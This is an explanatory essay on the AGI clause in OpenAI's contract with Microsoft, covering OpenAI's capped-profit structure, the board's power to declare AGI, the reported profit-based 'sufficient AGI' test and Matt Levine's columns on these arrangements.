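# Matt Levine on the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

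## The clause, the two companies and the columnist

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's right to use technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was set to end or shrink if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until then, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell them. AGI means, roughly, software that can do most of the work people do for money. The terms that set this limit became known as the AGI clause, and for most of that time OpenAI's own board was responsible for deciding when the company had created AGI.

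Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, has been writing about OpenAI's peculiar arrangements since 2023, mostly as comedy. Some of his best-known lines are about the cap on what OpenAI's investors could earn and OpenAI's plan for making money, rather than the AGI clause itself. His jokes are easier to understand once these arrangements have been explained.

### A charity that needed billions

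OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the charter to April 2018 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under this definition, a system qualifies by the work it can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages, and the charter has no test for any of them.

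In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty (a trustee's duty to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity. It promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power", and it expected to need a lot of money.

The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, it received only about $130 million of an original $1 billion pledge. Meanwhile, its research was getting more expensive. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Few donors give that much, and a charity can't raise money by selling shares.

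OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Investors in the company got a claim on its profits up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, called the return cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors had a cap of 100 times their money. TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns, and some people questioned whether it would limit anything in practice. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff, which would make even a cap of 100 times a real constraint. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

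The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

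### A billion dollars and a prefix

Four months later, on 22 July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider, supplying the data centres on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, wrote the announcement. He argued that building increasingly powerful AI requires a lot of capital for computing. The obvious way to cover the cost would be to build a product, he wrote, but that would mean changing OpenAI's focus. Instead, OpenAI intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them.

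This is the AGI clause in its first public form, and it amounts to the prefix in "pre-AGI". OpenAI would sell access to the technology it developed along the way to pay for building AGI, and would keep AGI for itself. In 2019 that may not have looked like much to give away. OpenAI had around 100 employees and no commercial product, and anything short of AGI could pass for a by-product of the research, though those by-products later included ChatGPT.

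Brockman also described AGI in the announcement, but not in the charter's words. He said it would master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and would master more fields than any one human. A system could plausibly meet that description but not the charter's if, for instance, it was superb at chemistry, law and history but still needed supervision to run an office. The difference could matter a great deal in a contract, though it did no harm in a press release.

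The companies did not publish their contracts. One of the best accounts comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviewed internal documents from both companies when it investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists two contracts from 2019, one on joint development and commercialisation and one that made Microsoft a partner in OpenAI's company. The companies replaced both in 2021 and again in January 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion, bringing its total to $13 billion. The 2023 commercial agreement had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030.

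According to the regulator's footnotes, the 2019 and 2021 contracts gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the board that would decide when Microsoft's licence stopped. Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 contracts left it out.

### What OpenAI had already published

The clause was public well before reporters took an interest in it. By Gizmodo's dating, it was in June 2023 that OpenAI put up a page on its website about its structure. "The board determines when we've attained AGI," OpenAI wrote there, in a passage that CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes at some length. OpenAI then repeated the charter's definition almost word for word. Such a system, it went on, is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", since those terms apply only to pre-AGI technology. Fortune (2024)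 quotes the same lines. (IP is intellectual property: here, the models and the know-how behind them.)

The press picked this up in November 2023. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reproduced a 13 November post by Sharon Goldman, whose story for the technology site VentureBeat drew attention to the board's role. According to the newsletter, an OpenAI employee had mentioned the board in response to criticism that OpenAI was too close to Microsoft. By then OpenAI's *Our structure* page had been online for about five months, and the words "pre-AGI" for more than four years. Four days after Goldman's post, the same board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its powers received much more coverage. OpenAI has since rewritten the page, and the current version no longer includes the passage on AGI and Microsoft's licence.

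The 2023 wording is narrower than many later summaries of the clause. It excludes the AGI system itself from Microsoft's licence, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models. The Competition and Markets Authority describes the licence similarly, as exclusive except for OpenAI's own identical rights and certain IP that OpenAI kept for itself, including IP relating to AGI. The New York Times, by contrast, reported in October 2024 that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technologies if OpenAI built AGI, and Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights would become null and void. OpenAI's published wording favours the narrower reading, although only the full contract could settle the question. The commercial difference may be small, because a licence to older models would not be worth much once OpenAI was selling a far better one to everyone else.

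### A licence, a share of profits and a share of sales

By 2023 Microsoft held three separate claims on OpenAI, and press accounts often run them together.

The technology licence gave Microsoft the right to use and sell OpenAI's technology, so it could put OpenAI's models into its own software, such as the Copilot assistants. At first Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising what the partnership produced, but from 2021 OpenAI could sell it too.

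Microsoft invested over $13 billion in return for nearly half of OpenAI's future profits, according to The Decoder. Its returns were capped, as other investors' were. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, noted in January 2025 that Microsoft's allocation reportedly stopped at $92 billion. That is about seven times $13 billion, far below the first investors' cap of 100 times their investment.

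Under the revenue share, each company owed the other a percentage of its sales from OpenAI's technology. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* (October 2025) puts Microsoft's portion at roughly 20%. Unlike a share of profits, a share of sales is owed whether or not the seller makes money. The Competition and Markets Authority puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.5 billion. A fifth of that would be about $700 million, which OpenAI would owe even in a year when it lost billions and its investors had no profits to divide.

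The AGI clause clearly applied to the technology licence, but it is harder to tell whether it also applied to the revenue share in the early years. OpenAI's 2023 phrase "other commercial terms" is broad enough to cover a revenue share, and a company with no licence to sell AGI would have no AGI sales of its own to share. By October 2025 the link was explicit, at least in press reports. According to Transformer, that month's deal let Microsoft keep receiving its 20% until an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

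The confusion matters most for the profit share. *Non-profit motives* describes AGI as not meant to generate a financial return, and gives Microsoft's "pre-AGI" licence as an example. But a licence determines who may use a system, not who collects the profits. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it offered investors a capped return "if we succeed at our mission", and the mission was to build AGI and share its benefits. The Economist's own article mentions that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it had created AGI. Under that arrangement, investors might well have received little money before AGI and a great deal after it.

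If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft would have been hurt as a customer, because it could not have put the new system into Copilot. As an investor, it would still have had a claim on any profits the system earned, up to its cap, so the declaration might well have enriched it. Nobody had the numbers needed to work out the net effect, such as how much of Microsoft's own business would by then have depended on OpenAI's models.

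This tension lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock and Microsoft ended up with roughly 27% of the company. The licence and the revenue share remained tied to AGI for another six months.

### What the clause was for

Brockman gave no reason in his 2019 announcement for stopping the licence at AGI. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that the clause was meant to ensure that a company like Microsoft did not misuse AGI. That purpose fits the charter's pledge about concentrated power. It also fits the structure of the deal, because a nonprofit that exists to spread the benefits of AGI would be acting against its purpose if it signed over exclusive rights in advance to a company whose duty is to its own shareholders.

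Altman made a related point in 2020, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might end up owning everything of value the universe would ever produce, and that it was "not okay" for one group of investors to hold that much. This is strictly an argument for the return cap, which limited how much money Microsoft could make from AGI. The clause dealt with what Microsoft could do with the technology. OpenAI needed both, because a company could still do plenty of harm with the technology after losing any further claim on the profits, and could still end up with most of the money without a licence.

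The clause had an obvious weakness as a safeguard. It kept AGI away from Microsoft by leaving it with OpenAI, so the public's protection depended on the nonprofit board's judgement and independence. The clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power, and by the autumn of 2024, according to the Times, OpenAI's executives had come to see it as a way to get a better contract.

### The columnist

Levine writes Money Stuff, a newsletter that Bloomberg Opinion sends out on weekday afternoons to about 500,000 readers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny* (2025). Before journalism he was a mergers lawyer and then spent four years at Goldman Sachs, on a desk that sold companies complicated trades in their own stock, often with a tax or accounting advantage. "Contracts are fun," he told the magazine. He often takes a strange contract term literally and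 works through its consequences, frequently in an imaginary conversation. In March 2025 he did this with the term "in operation", after a New Jersey mall with a 14-storey waterslide and about five million visitors a year argued through its lawyers that it was not actually operating. In his dialogue, investors ask for their cut of a business that is plainly selling widgets, and the company replies that, technically, full commercial operation has not begun. The AGI clause has the same structure, because money depends on whether an event has happened and one side is better off if it hasn't. Levine also told the interviewer Emmanuel Olunkwa (2026), in *Matt Levine*, that he tends to look at structure before personality, and that a nonprofit in control of a for-profit company "almost guarantees internal friction".

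Levine bases his account of OpenAI on what *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) calls a "dumb simple model". A nonprofit has control and a mission, a company hires the staff and sells the product, and investors are entitled to different shares of future profit, all of which were capped until recently. In his 2023 fantasy about the end of capitalism, which Willison reprints as his favourite commentary on OpenAI and AGI, the nonprofit board hands the investors a cheque for their capped return, says goodbye, and goes back to running a superintelligence for humanity. The investors wail, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms. The joke is about the return cap. *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (Levine, 2025) repeated another of his lines that December, "We will create God and then ask it for money". This line summarises the business model Altman proposed in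 2019, not the cap or the clause. Altman's plan was to build an artificial superintelligence, ask it how to make money, and do that.

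## A board with the power to declare AGI

Levine wrote his story about the end of capitalism on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Investors and nearly all of the staff wanted Altman back. In the story, OpenAI has a new chief executive and an artificial superintelligence. In the ending, which Willison (2023) posted on his blog the same day, the board pays off the wailing investors and says "bye". The superintelligence turns out to be benign and quickly solves everyone's problems. In the age of abundance that follows, nobody needs "any Microsoft products", and capitalism comes to an end.

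The return cap is the only contract term that matters in this ending. Nobody votes that AGI has arrived or disputes that it has, and Microsoft's licence never comes up. Microsoft does badly because its customers have no problems left to solve, and keeping the licence wouldn't have helped.

The cap would also have been much easier to apply than the AGI clause, which depended on someone's opinion of a piece of software. If an investor is owed at most $1 billion and has received $1 billion, the company owes nothing more, and an accountant can check that.

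Levine was right that the investors had agreed to something like this. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* quotes OpenAI's terms, which warned them that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. The investors Levine describes do fairly well by that standard, since they at least get a cheque. The cheque would also have grown if the board waited. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that a rule change let the cap of 100 times an investment rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that compounds, the cap doubles in about four years.

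### Who the board answered to

The same board had the power to declare AGI. Investors had no seats on it, which The Economist notes is unusual for a startup. The next day Levine, in *OpenAI*, asked whom the directors answered to, and suggested "no one?" and then "Their own consciences?" A company's directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out, but a charity has no shareholders, so its directors' main duties are to its mission.

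That column is about the power to fire people and shut things down, and the AGI clause doesn't appear in it. Almost all of OpenAI's staff had just signed a letter demanding that the board resign. According to the letter, the board had told management that letting the company be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". Levine agreed with the board in principle. OpenAI's mission was to build AGI if it could do so safely, and if it couldn't, "you delete the code and burn down the building". He thought the board had to make that decision, because people who have spent years building something are too conflicted to destroy it.

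He didn't think the board was necessarily right, though. He guessed he would bet on the staff, who knew more about AI, and pointed out that competitors would happily hire them if OpenAI collapsed. He also noted that a nonprofit is in trouble if all its staff quit, while directors are "pretty replaceable". Altman was back by Tuesday night, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

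The staff revolt showed how little the board could do against united opposition, but it is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the board had declared AGI. Dismissing Altman put the staff's money at risk, because they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Declaring AGI would have hurt Microsoft first, and employees might have gained if OpenAI could then sell its best system without sharing the rights. They would have had more reason to object if they expected Microsoft to respond by withholding money or computing power.

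The change of directors may have mattered more. Herrman (2024), in *Microsoft Has an OpenAI Problem*, wrote that the old board had been purged and that the new one was loyal to Altman. If he was right, the people who would decide whether AGI had arrived were now much closer to the people negotiating with Microsoft.

### The risk that the board would never declare

A board can also abuse this kind of power by failing to declare AGI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, claimed in a lawsuit in early 2024 that GPT-4, released the year before, was already AGI. He alleged that the board had failed in its duty to declare it, and that OpenAI had given Microsoft technology that the licence was supposed to exclude.

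Fortune's *The legal premise of Elon Musk's OpenAI lawsuit is weak* (2024) rejected Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI and reported that few people accepted it. GPT-4 could write a passable legal memo but could not hold most jobs without a person checking its work, so it fell well short of the charter's definition. Still, Musk had identified a real incentive. A declaration of AGI would have taken OpenAI's best models away from its largest backer, so a board that wanted to keep the money coming had a reason to decide, year after year, that the latest system wasn't quite AGI.

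Declaring AGI would have been self-destructive while OpenAI needed Microsoft more than Microsoft needed it. The threat to do so became more useful as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers.

### A path to a better contract

The New York Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had spent a year trying to renegotiate with Microsoft, hoping to get more computing power and cut its enormous expenses. Microsoft's executives had become worried that their AI work depended too heavily on OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said privately that Altman's dismissal shocked and concerned him, according to five people who knew of his comments.

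The Times reported, citing one person familiar with the negotiations, that OpenAI's executives saw the clause, which let the board decide when AGI had arrived, as "a path to a better contract". Even with only one source, the claim is plausible, since anyone who can cancel part of a deal whenever they choose can trade that power for better terms.

Herrman offered several possible reasons why Microsoft agreed to this. It may have thought AGI was too far off for the clause to matter. It may have trusted the nonprofit board to be responsible, or at least predictable, and to reach its decision long after Microsoft had made its money back. Or it may have misjudged OpenAI. The first two reasons seem reasonable for 2019 but are harder to believe for January 2023, when Microsoft invested far more money just after the launch of ChatGPT. By then, however, the contract reportedly had a second test, called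 sufficient AGI, which was tied to profits and gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration.

Levine's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), published the same month, is about how much stock Microsoft should receive in exchange for its capped share of profits, and doesn't mention the AGI clause. In it, Levine jokes about OpenAI's warning that investors should treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Goldman Sachs was now advising OpenAI, which would do better in the exchange if Microsoft's claim looked small. Levine said of the warning, "I assume that will be on the first page of Goldman's deck." He added that in his own years at Goldman he had never told a client not to worry about a valuation because AGI might change the role of money, and that it gave him "physical pain" to admit it.

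The joke is about valuation, but the AGI clause had the same difficulty. Both companies were using ordinary commercial methods to bargain over an event that OpenAI said might make ordinary commerce irrelevant.

### The argument in 2025

In February 2025, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Nadella said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce that it had reached AGI. Benchmark hacking means getting a good score on a test without becoming much better at what the test is supposed to measure. Nadella had a fair point, since there is no agreed test for AGI, but he also ran Microsoft, which stood to lose if OpenAI made the announcement.

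By the summer the talks had turned acrimonious. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises reporting that the companies were stuck partly because they couldn't agree on what AGI meant, even though their contract used the term. OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. In this account, a declaration would let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to future technology, which again suggests that Microsoft would have kept the models it already had.

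WIRED reported in July 2025 that if Microsoft disagreed with a declaration, its remedy was to sue. The contract also limited Microsoft's own work on AGI, which made the threat considerably worse because Microsoft couldn't freely build a replacement if it lost OpenAI as a supplier. It wasn't well placed to build one anyway. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, wrote in June that Microsoft had been building its own models but couldn't get them into the top 100 on public rankings.

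Fortune (2025) later reported that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. It had reason to, because OpenAI alone could declare AGI and would have been better off, at least on paper, after doing so.

### What stood in the way

The threat of a lawsuit from Microsoft might not have been a strong deterrent. The commercial agreement ran until 2030. If OpenAI had declared AGI in mid-2025 and Microsoft had won in court three years later, Microsoft would have recovered about two years of its licence, after spending three years selling older models against OpenAI's newer ones. A judge could have ordered OpenAI to keep sharing its technology during the case or to pay damages afterwards, but Microsoft could not have counted on either.

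It would also have been an odd trial. Evans called AGI "a thought experiment" and doubted that anyone could define it in court. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists practical problems, such as whether anyone can measure a system's abilities before it is deployed, and what to do if legal or ethical concerns slow deployment. Suppose a model could do most office work, but hospitals and banks weren't yet allowed to use it. OpenAI could argue that the model's abilities made it AGI, while Microsoft could reply that people were still doing much of the work, and the charter's definition would not clearly settle the dispute.

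The Daily Star compares the contract with catastrophe bonds. An insurer sells these bonds to investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a particular disaster happens. Many of the bonds use a measurement, such as the air pressure at the centre of a hurricane, to decide whether investors lose money, because the two sides would otherwise argue about how bad the storm was. Neither side controls the weather or the official reading, whereas OpenAI's own board had the power to declare AGI under the contract with Microsoft.

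Vagueness would probably have helped OpenAI if the contract left the decision entirely to its board. Microsoft would then have had to show that the directors had abused their discretion, which is harder than showing that they were wrong. But American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, and a party can breach that duty by using a discretionary power for an improper purpose. How much the duty would have limited the board depends on the contract's wording and which state's law applied, and the companies have published neither.

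A good-faith case would have depended on why the board acted. Directors who had tested a system, taken outside advice and recorded their reasons would have been in a decent position. A declaration made in the middle of a contract negotiation would have been hard to defend, particularly after the Times had reported that executives saw the clause as a way to get better terms. The more openly OpenAI used the clause as a threat, the harder it would have been to justify invoking it.

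OpenAI also needed things from Microsoft that declaring AGI could not provide, including computing power. It was asking for more of it in 2024, and declaring AGI would have been unlikely to help. This reason for holding back had weakened by June 2025, when, as Evans noted, OpenAI was also turning to Google for infrastructure and planning a $500 billion data-centre project called Stargate.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to swap Microsoft's capped share of profits for stock as part of becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Herrman reports that OpenAI had promised its newest investors to make that change within two years or give their money back. Levine pointed out in October 2024 that OpenAI could have become a for-profit company without the swap, leaving Microsoft's old claim in place. But new shareholders would then have had to work out what that claim was worth before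 they could value their own shares, which would have made the shares hard to sell. So Microsoft could do real damage just by refusing to agree to the swap.

The real dispute differs most from Levine's 2023 story in how much the board still needed from its investor. In the story, the board can say "bye" because it already has a superintelligence and needs nothing more from its investors. OpenAI's board would have had to say it to Microsoft while OpenAI was still using Microsoft's data centres and wanted its signature.

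OpenAI's executives seem to have understood that the clause might not be enough. In June 2025, they discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI weighs "nuclear option" of antitrust complaint against Microsoft*). That would have been slow and public, and the government would have decided the outcome. They would have had little reason to consider it if a board vote could safely free the company.

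## Profit as the test of AGI

A board vote might not have been enough to cut Microsoft off. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies' 2023 agreement contained a second, financial test. Under the definition Molla quotes in *Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents that OpenAI had sent to investors put those profits at about $100 billion, according to the passage Willison reprints.

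The contract reportedly called this "sufficient AGI." The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system had to outperform humans at most valuable work and also be worth a great deal of money to early investors.

WIRED later reported that Microsoft had to agree that a system met the profit test, but could not unreasonably refuse. Leases often put a similar limit on a landlord's right to refuse a subtenant. OpenAI's board could decide alone whether a system met the charter's definition, but under the profit test a judge would have looked at Microsoft's reasons for refusing. Microsoft would probably have needed only sensible doubts, which are easy to raise about an AI company's future profits.

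It is less clear how the two tests fitted together. "Only when" suggests that OpenAI had to pass both before Microsoft lost anything. But then the threat to declare AGI in 2025 would have had little force, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have treated it that way. Perhaps a declaration by the board had some effect of its own. The Decoder also repeats a claim by one of The Information's sources that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If no other terms applied, the clause would have had hardly any effect before 2030, and the companies' dispute in 2025 would be hard to explain.

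### Able to earn it

Many retellings leave out the word "ability". heise online's *General artificial intelligence* says a model becomes AGI "as soon as it generates at least 100 billion dollars in profit". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* also describes OpenAI actually generating the money. The writer guesses that the figure is annual, but admits being unable to open the original article.

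The difference determines whether OpenAI could ever have used the clause. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and its commercial agreement with Microsoft ran only until 2030. If OpenAI had to earn $100 billion first, the agreement would almost certainly have expired before it could use the clause. Under the reported wording, OpenAI could have used the clause while still losing money, by showing that a new system would earn enough later.

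The reported wording doesn't specify a period for earning the profits. If the $100 billion had to be earned in a single year, the company would be among the most profitable in the world. But "maximum total profits" reads more naturally as a running total, and a business that makes $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years. Plenty of software companies could do that without AGI. The full contract may well set a deadline or specify how to discount distant profits. If it doesn't, lawyers would have had plenty of room to argue about whether the test had been met.

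The target may also have been rising. It depended on the most that investors could receive, so the reported 20% annual rise in their caps would have increased it. If that rise applied to every cap in the total from 2025, and compounded, $100 billion would become about $250 billion by 2030. OpenAI's systems would then have needed 20% more earning power each year to stay equally close to the contract's definition of AGI.

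### Where the money would have gone

Two months before The Information's report, Levine had worked through what Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits might be worth. *Who Owns OpenAI?*, his column of 21 October 2024, takes its figures from the Wall Street Journal's account of the profit waterfall, which set the order and the shares in which OpenAI would divide its profits. Microsoft's part went like this:

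- It got nothing from the first $194 million, which went to earlier investors.
- It got 75% of the next $17.3 billion. Those early investors and OpenAI's employees shared the other 25%.
- After that it got 49%, up to a cap that Levine didn't know. Employees got 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%.
- Above the cap it got nothing, and the nonprofit took everything.

The percentages work like tax brackets, each applying only to its own slice of OpenAI's lifetime profits. If those profits came to $20 billion, Microsoft would get nothing from the first slice, about $13 billion from the second, and 49% of the remaining $2.5 billion, or about $1.2 billion. That makes $14.2 billion, or 71% of the total.

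| OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $600 million | 60% |
| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | 71% |
| $100 billion | $53.4 billion | 53% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% |

The $100 billion row applies Levine's method to The Information's later figure, and the other results are his. He chose $157 billion because investors had just valued OpenAI at that amount, which he took as a crude guess at its future profits. Microsoft's share peaks at about 74%, when total profits reach $17.5 billion, and then falls. Levine pointed out that Microsoft's share would round to zero if OpenAI made $1 quadrillion.

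The $100 billion row also shows that the profit test is ambiguous. The test requires enough profit to pay the early investors everything they could ever receive. But if OpenAI made $100 billion in total, Microsoft would get only about $53 billion, largely because employees take 41% of the biggest slice. FTC staff noted a reported limit of $92 billion on Microsoft's share. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI would have to make about $179 billion before Microsoft received that much. So the $100 billion is probably the amount investors would take out, and OpenAI would have needed to be capable of earning much more. If the $100 billion was instead OpenAI's total profit, Microsoft's cap can't have been much above $53 billion, or about four times its investment.

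On either reading, the cap was lower than the $137.5 billion in the last row of the table. Levine had picked that number, ten times Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment, as an illustration. The order of magnitude seemed plausible to him, but he wrote in a footnote that "I have no idea what Microsoft's cap is".

With that cap, Microsoft would stop collecting once OpenAI's total profits reached about $272 billion. The figure follows from a made-up cap, but it has since been repeated as Levine's estimate of the real one. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that Levine "estimated the old profit cap only going up to about $272 billion".

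Correcting the number strengthens thezvi's view that the nonprofit gave up an enormous amount when OpenAI dropped the caps. Suppose profits are $1 trillion and, as Levine assumes, everything above the threshold goes to the nonprofit. With a threshold of $272 billion, the nonprofit gets roughly $730 billion. If Microsoft's cap was $92 billion, the threshold falls to $179 billion and the nonprofit gets about $820 billion. The gap between investors and the nonprofit grows in more extreme forecasts. The same post quotes Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft would receive less than 1%.

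### The bankers' problem

The arithmetic mattered because Microsoft was to exchange a percentage of profits that changed with their size for stock worth a fixed percentage of the company. To agree on how much stock Microsoft should get, the two sides had to agree, at least roughly, on how much money OpenAI would ever make.

Microsoft hired Morgan Stanley, and OpenAI hired Goldman Sachs. In Levine's telling, Morgan Stanley's job was to argue that the profits wouldn't be all that large, so Microsoft should get about 75% of the stock. Goldman's was to argue that they would be "absolutely astronomical", so Microsoft should be happy with 10%. According to OpenAI, Microsoft eventually got roughly 27%, which is much closer to 10% than to 75%.

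In this setting, Levine joked about Goldman opening its presentation with OpenAI's warning that money might not matter much after AGI. A valuation adds up future dollars on the assumption that people will still want them. If Microsoft took the warning seriously, it could not use a forecast to value its stake, and it might as well accept 10% and stop arguing. Levine hoped that AI tools would one day put "Don't worry about the valuation, silly humans" in all their banking models.

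In another footnote, Levine noted that Goldman could try the opposite argument, that OpenAI's lifetime profits would stay below $194 million. Microsoft would then be entitled to nothing, because the first $194 million went entirely to other investors. He wrote that this "seems harder."

The profit test would have given each side a second reason to make its argument about OpenAI's future profits, though Levine couldn't have known this in October because The Information hadn't yet reported the test. A forecast of astronomical profits would have reduced Microsoft's share of the stock and helped OpenAI show that it had sufficient AGI. Microsoft therefore had two reasons to argue for a lower forecast. In a dispute over the clause, it might have had to argue in court that OpenAI, in which it had invested more than $13 billion, would never make much money.

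### Asking the machine

OpenAI's early thinking about profits would not have helped much in forecasting them. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*, quotes a 2019 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had "no idea" how it might. He said it had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman agreed that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, a television comedy about startups.

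Levine's line "We will create God and then ask it for money" is funny partly because it is so close to what Altman said. Levine calls the superintelligence "God," and OpenAI planned to ask it for something rather modest, a return for investors.

Levine doesn't seem to have written about the $100 billion report, but the profit test fits oddly well with Altman's plan to build AGI and then have it find a way to earn investors a return. Under the contract, a system can count as AGI only if it could generate that return. If OpenAI had asked a new model how to make $100 billion and received a very convincing answer, it could have presented the answer to Microsoft as evidence of sufficient AGI before anyone had made any money from it.

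By October 2025 OpenAI was apparently getting into advertising, affiliate shopping links and porn, and Levine joked that a language model trained on the internet would come up with exactly those ways to make money. These can be good businesses, but none of them needs a system that outperforms humans at most work, so it mattered that the profit test supplemented the charter's definition of AGI rather than replacing it.

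The profit test also brings the contract closer to Levine's 2023 story, although Levine doesn't make the connection. Under the test, the return caps determined when the licence could end, so for the purposes of the contract, OpenAI would reach AGI when it could afford to write the cheque in the story.

In Levine's story, the investors get their money before the board dismisses them. The real contract was worse for Microsoft in one respect, because its licence could have ended as soon as OpenAI was able to earn the money. Microsoft might then have waited years for its share of the profits from a system it was no longer allowed to sell.

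### What profit can measure

Profit has advantages over the charter's definition as a test to argue about in court. Judges regularly deal with disputed profit forecasts when they value companies or award damages for lost business. The two sides' experts disagree about prices, customers and costs, but everyone knows what kind of evidence counts.

Other industries have gone further and tied payments to things that hardly anyone can dispute. Catastrophe bonds came to rely on measurements only after disputes such as a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, according to The Daily Star. When one drug company buys another, part of the price often depends on whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date. An auditor could have checked a test based on profits already earned with similar certainty. Much of that certainty was lost when the test became the "ability to generate" profits. The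 companies may have had little choice, because they didn't expect the profits to arrive before the agreement ended.

Thurrott argues that AGI is a technical term and that defining it by OpenAI's profits is "patently ludicrous". That is a bit harsh, since OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work from the start. But a system can do valuable work without making a profit from it.

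If three companies, within a few months of each other, built systems that could do almost any office job, they would compete on price and their customers would keep most of the benefit. Perhaps none of the three would ever make $100 billion. OpenAI's system would then be AGI under the charter but fail the test in the contract. The same could happen if OpenAI took its mission seriously and offered the system to schools and hospitals at cost, although it could argue that the system was still *able* to make the money. In both cases Microsoft would have had a reasonable argument for keeping its licence to a system that really was AGI, which the original clause existed to prevent. The profit test protected Microsoft from an early declaration partly by weakening that safeguard.

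It also had little to do with how AI companies talk about AGI in public. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘Lots More Apples & Oranges’ in AI* that when Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the demonstrations showed a model drafting a tax return and laying out a circuit board.

OpenAI's plans to restructure also weakened the test. In the same month as The Information's report, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* said that investors now wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Conventional equity has no maximum return. Once early investors had exchanged their capped claims for it, the "maximum total profits" that a system had to be able to generate to count as AGI would no longer exist, unless the contract had fixed the figure in dollars. Both companies were also reportedly thinking about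 removing the AGI clause.

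## How the clause was narrowed and then dropped

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the AGI clause in October 2025 and removed most or all of it in April 2026. Before that, OpenAI had moved to drop its return caps. In May 2025 Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies. Everyone would get ordinary stock, and the nonprofit would stay in control.

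The title of Levine's 6 May column, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, was about right, because Altman's plan changed only one part of Levine's simple model of OpenAI, the investors' claims on future profits.

Altman's reason for dropping the caps also applies to Microsoft's licence, though the licence isn't part of that model. If several companies are going to build AGI, keeping OpenAI's version from Microsoft achieves less, because Microsoft can license another company's or build its own.

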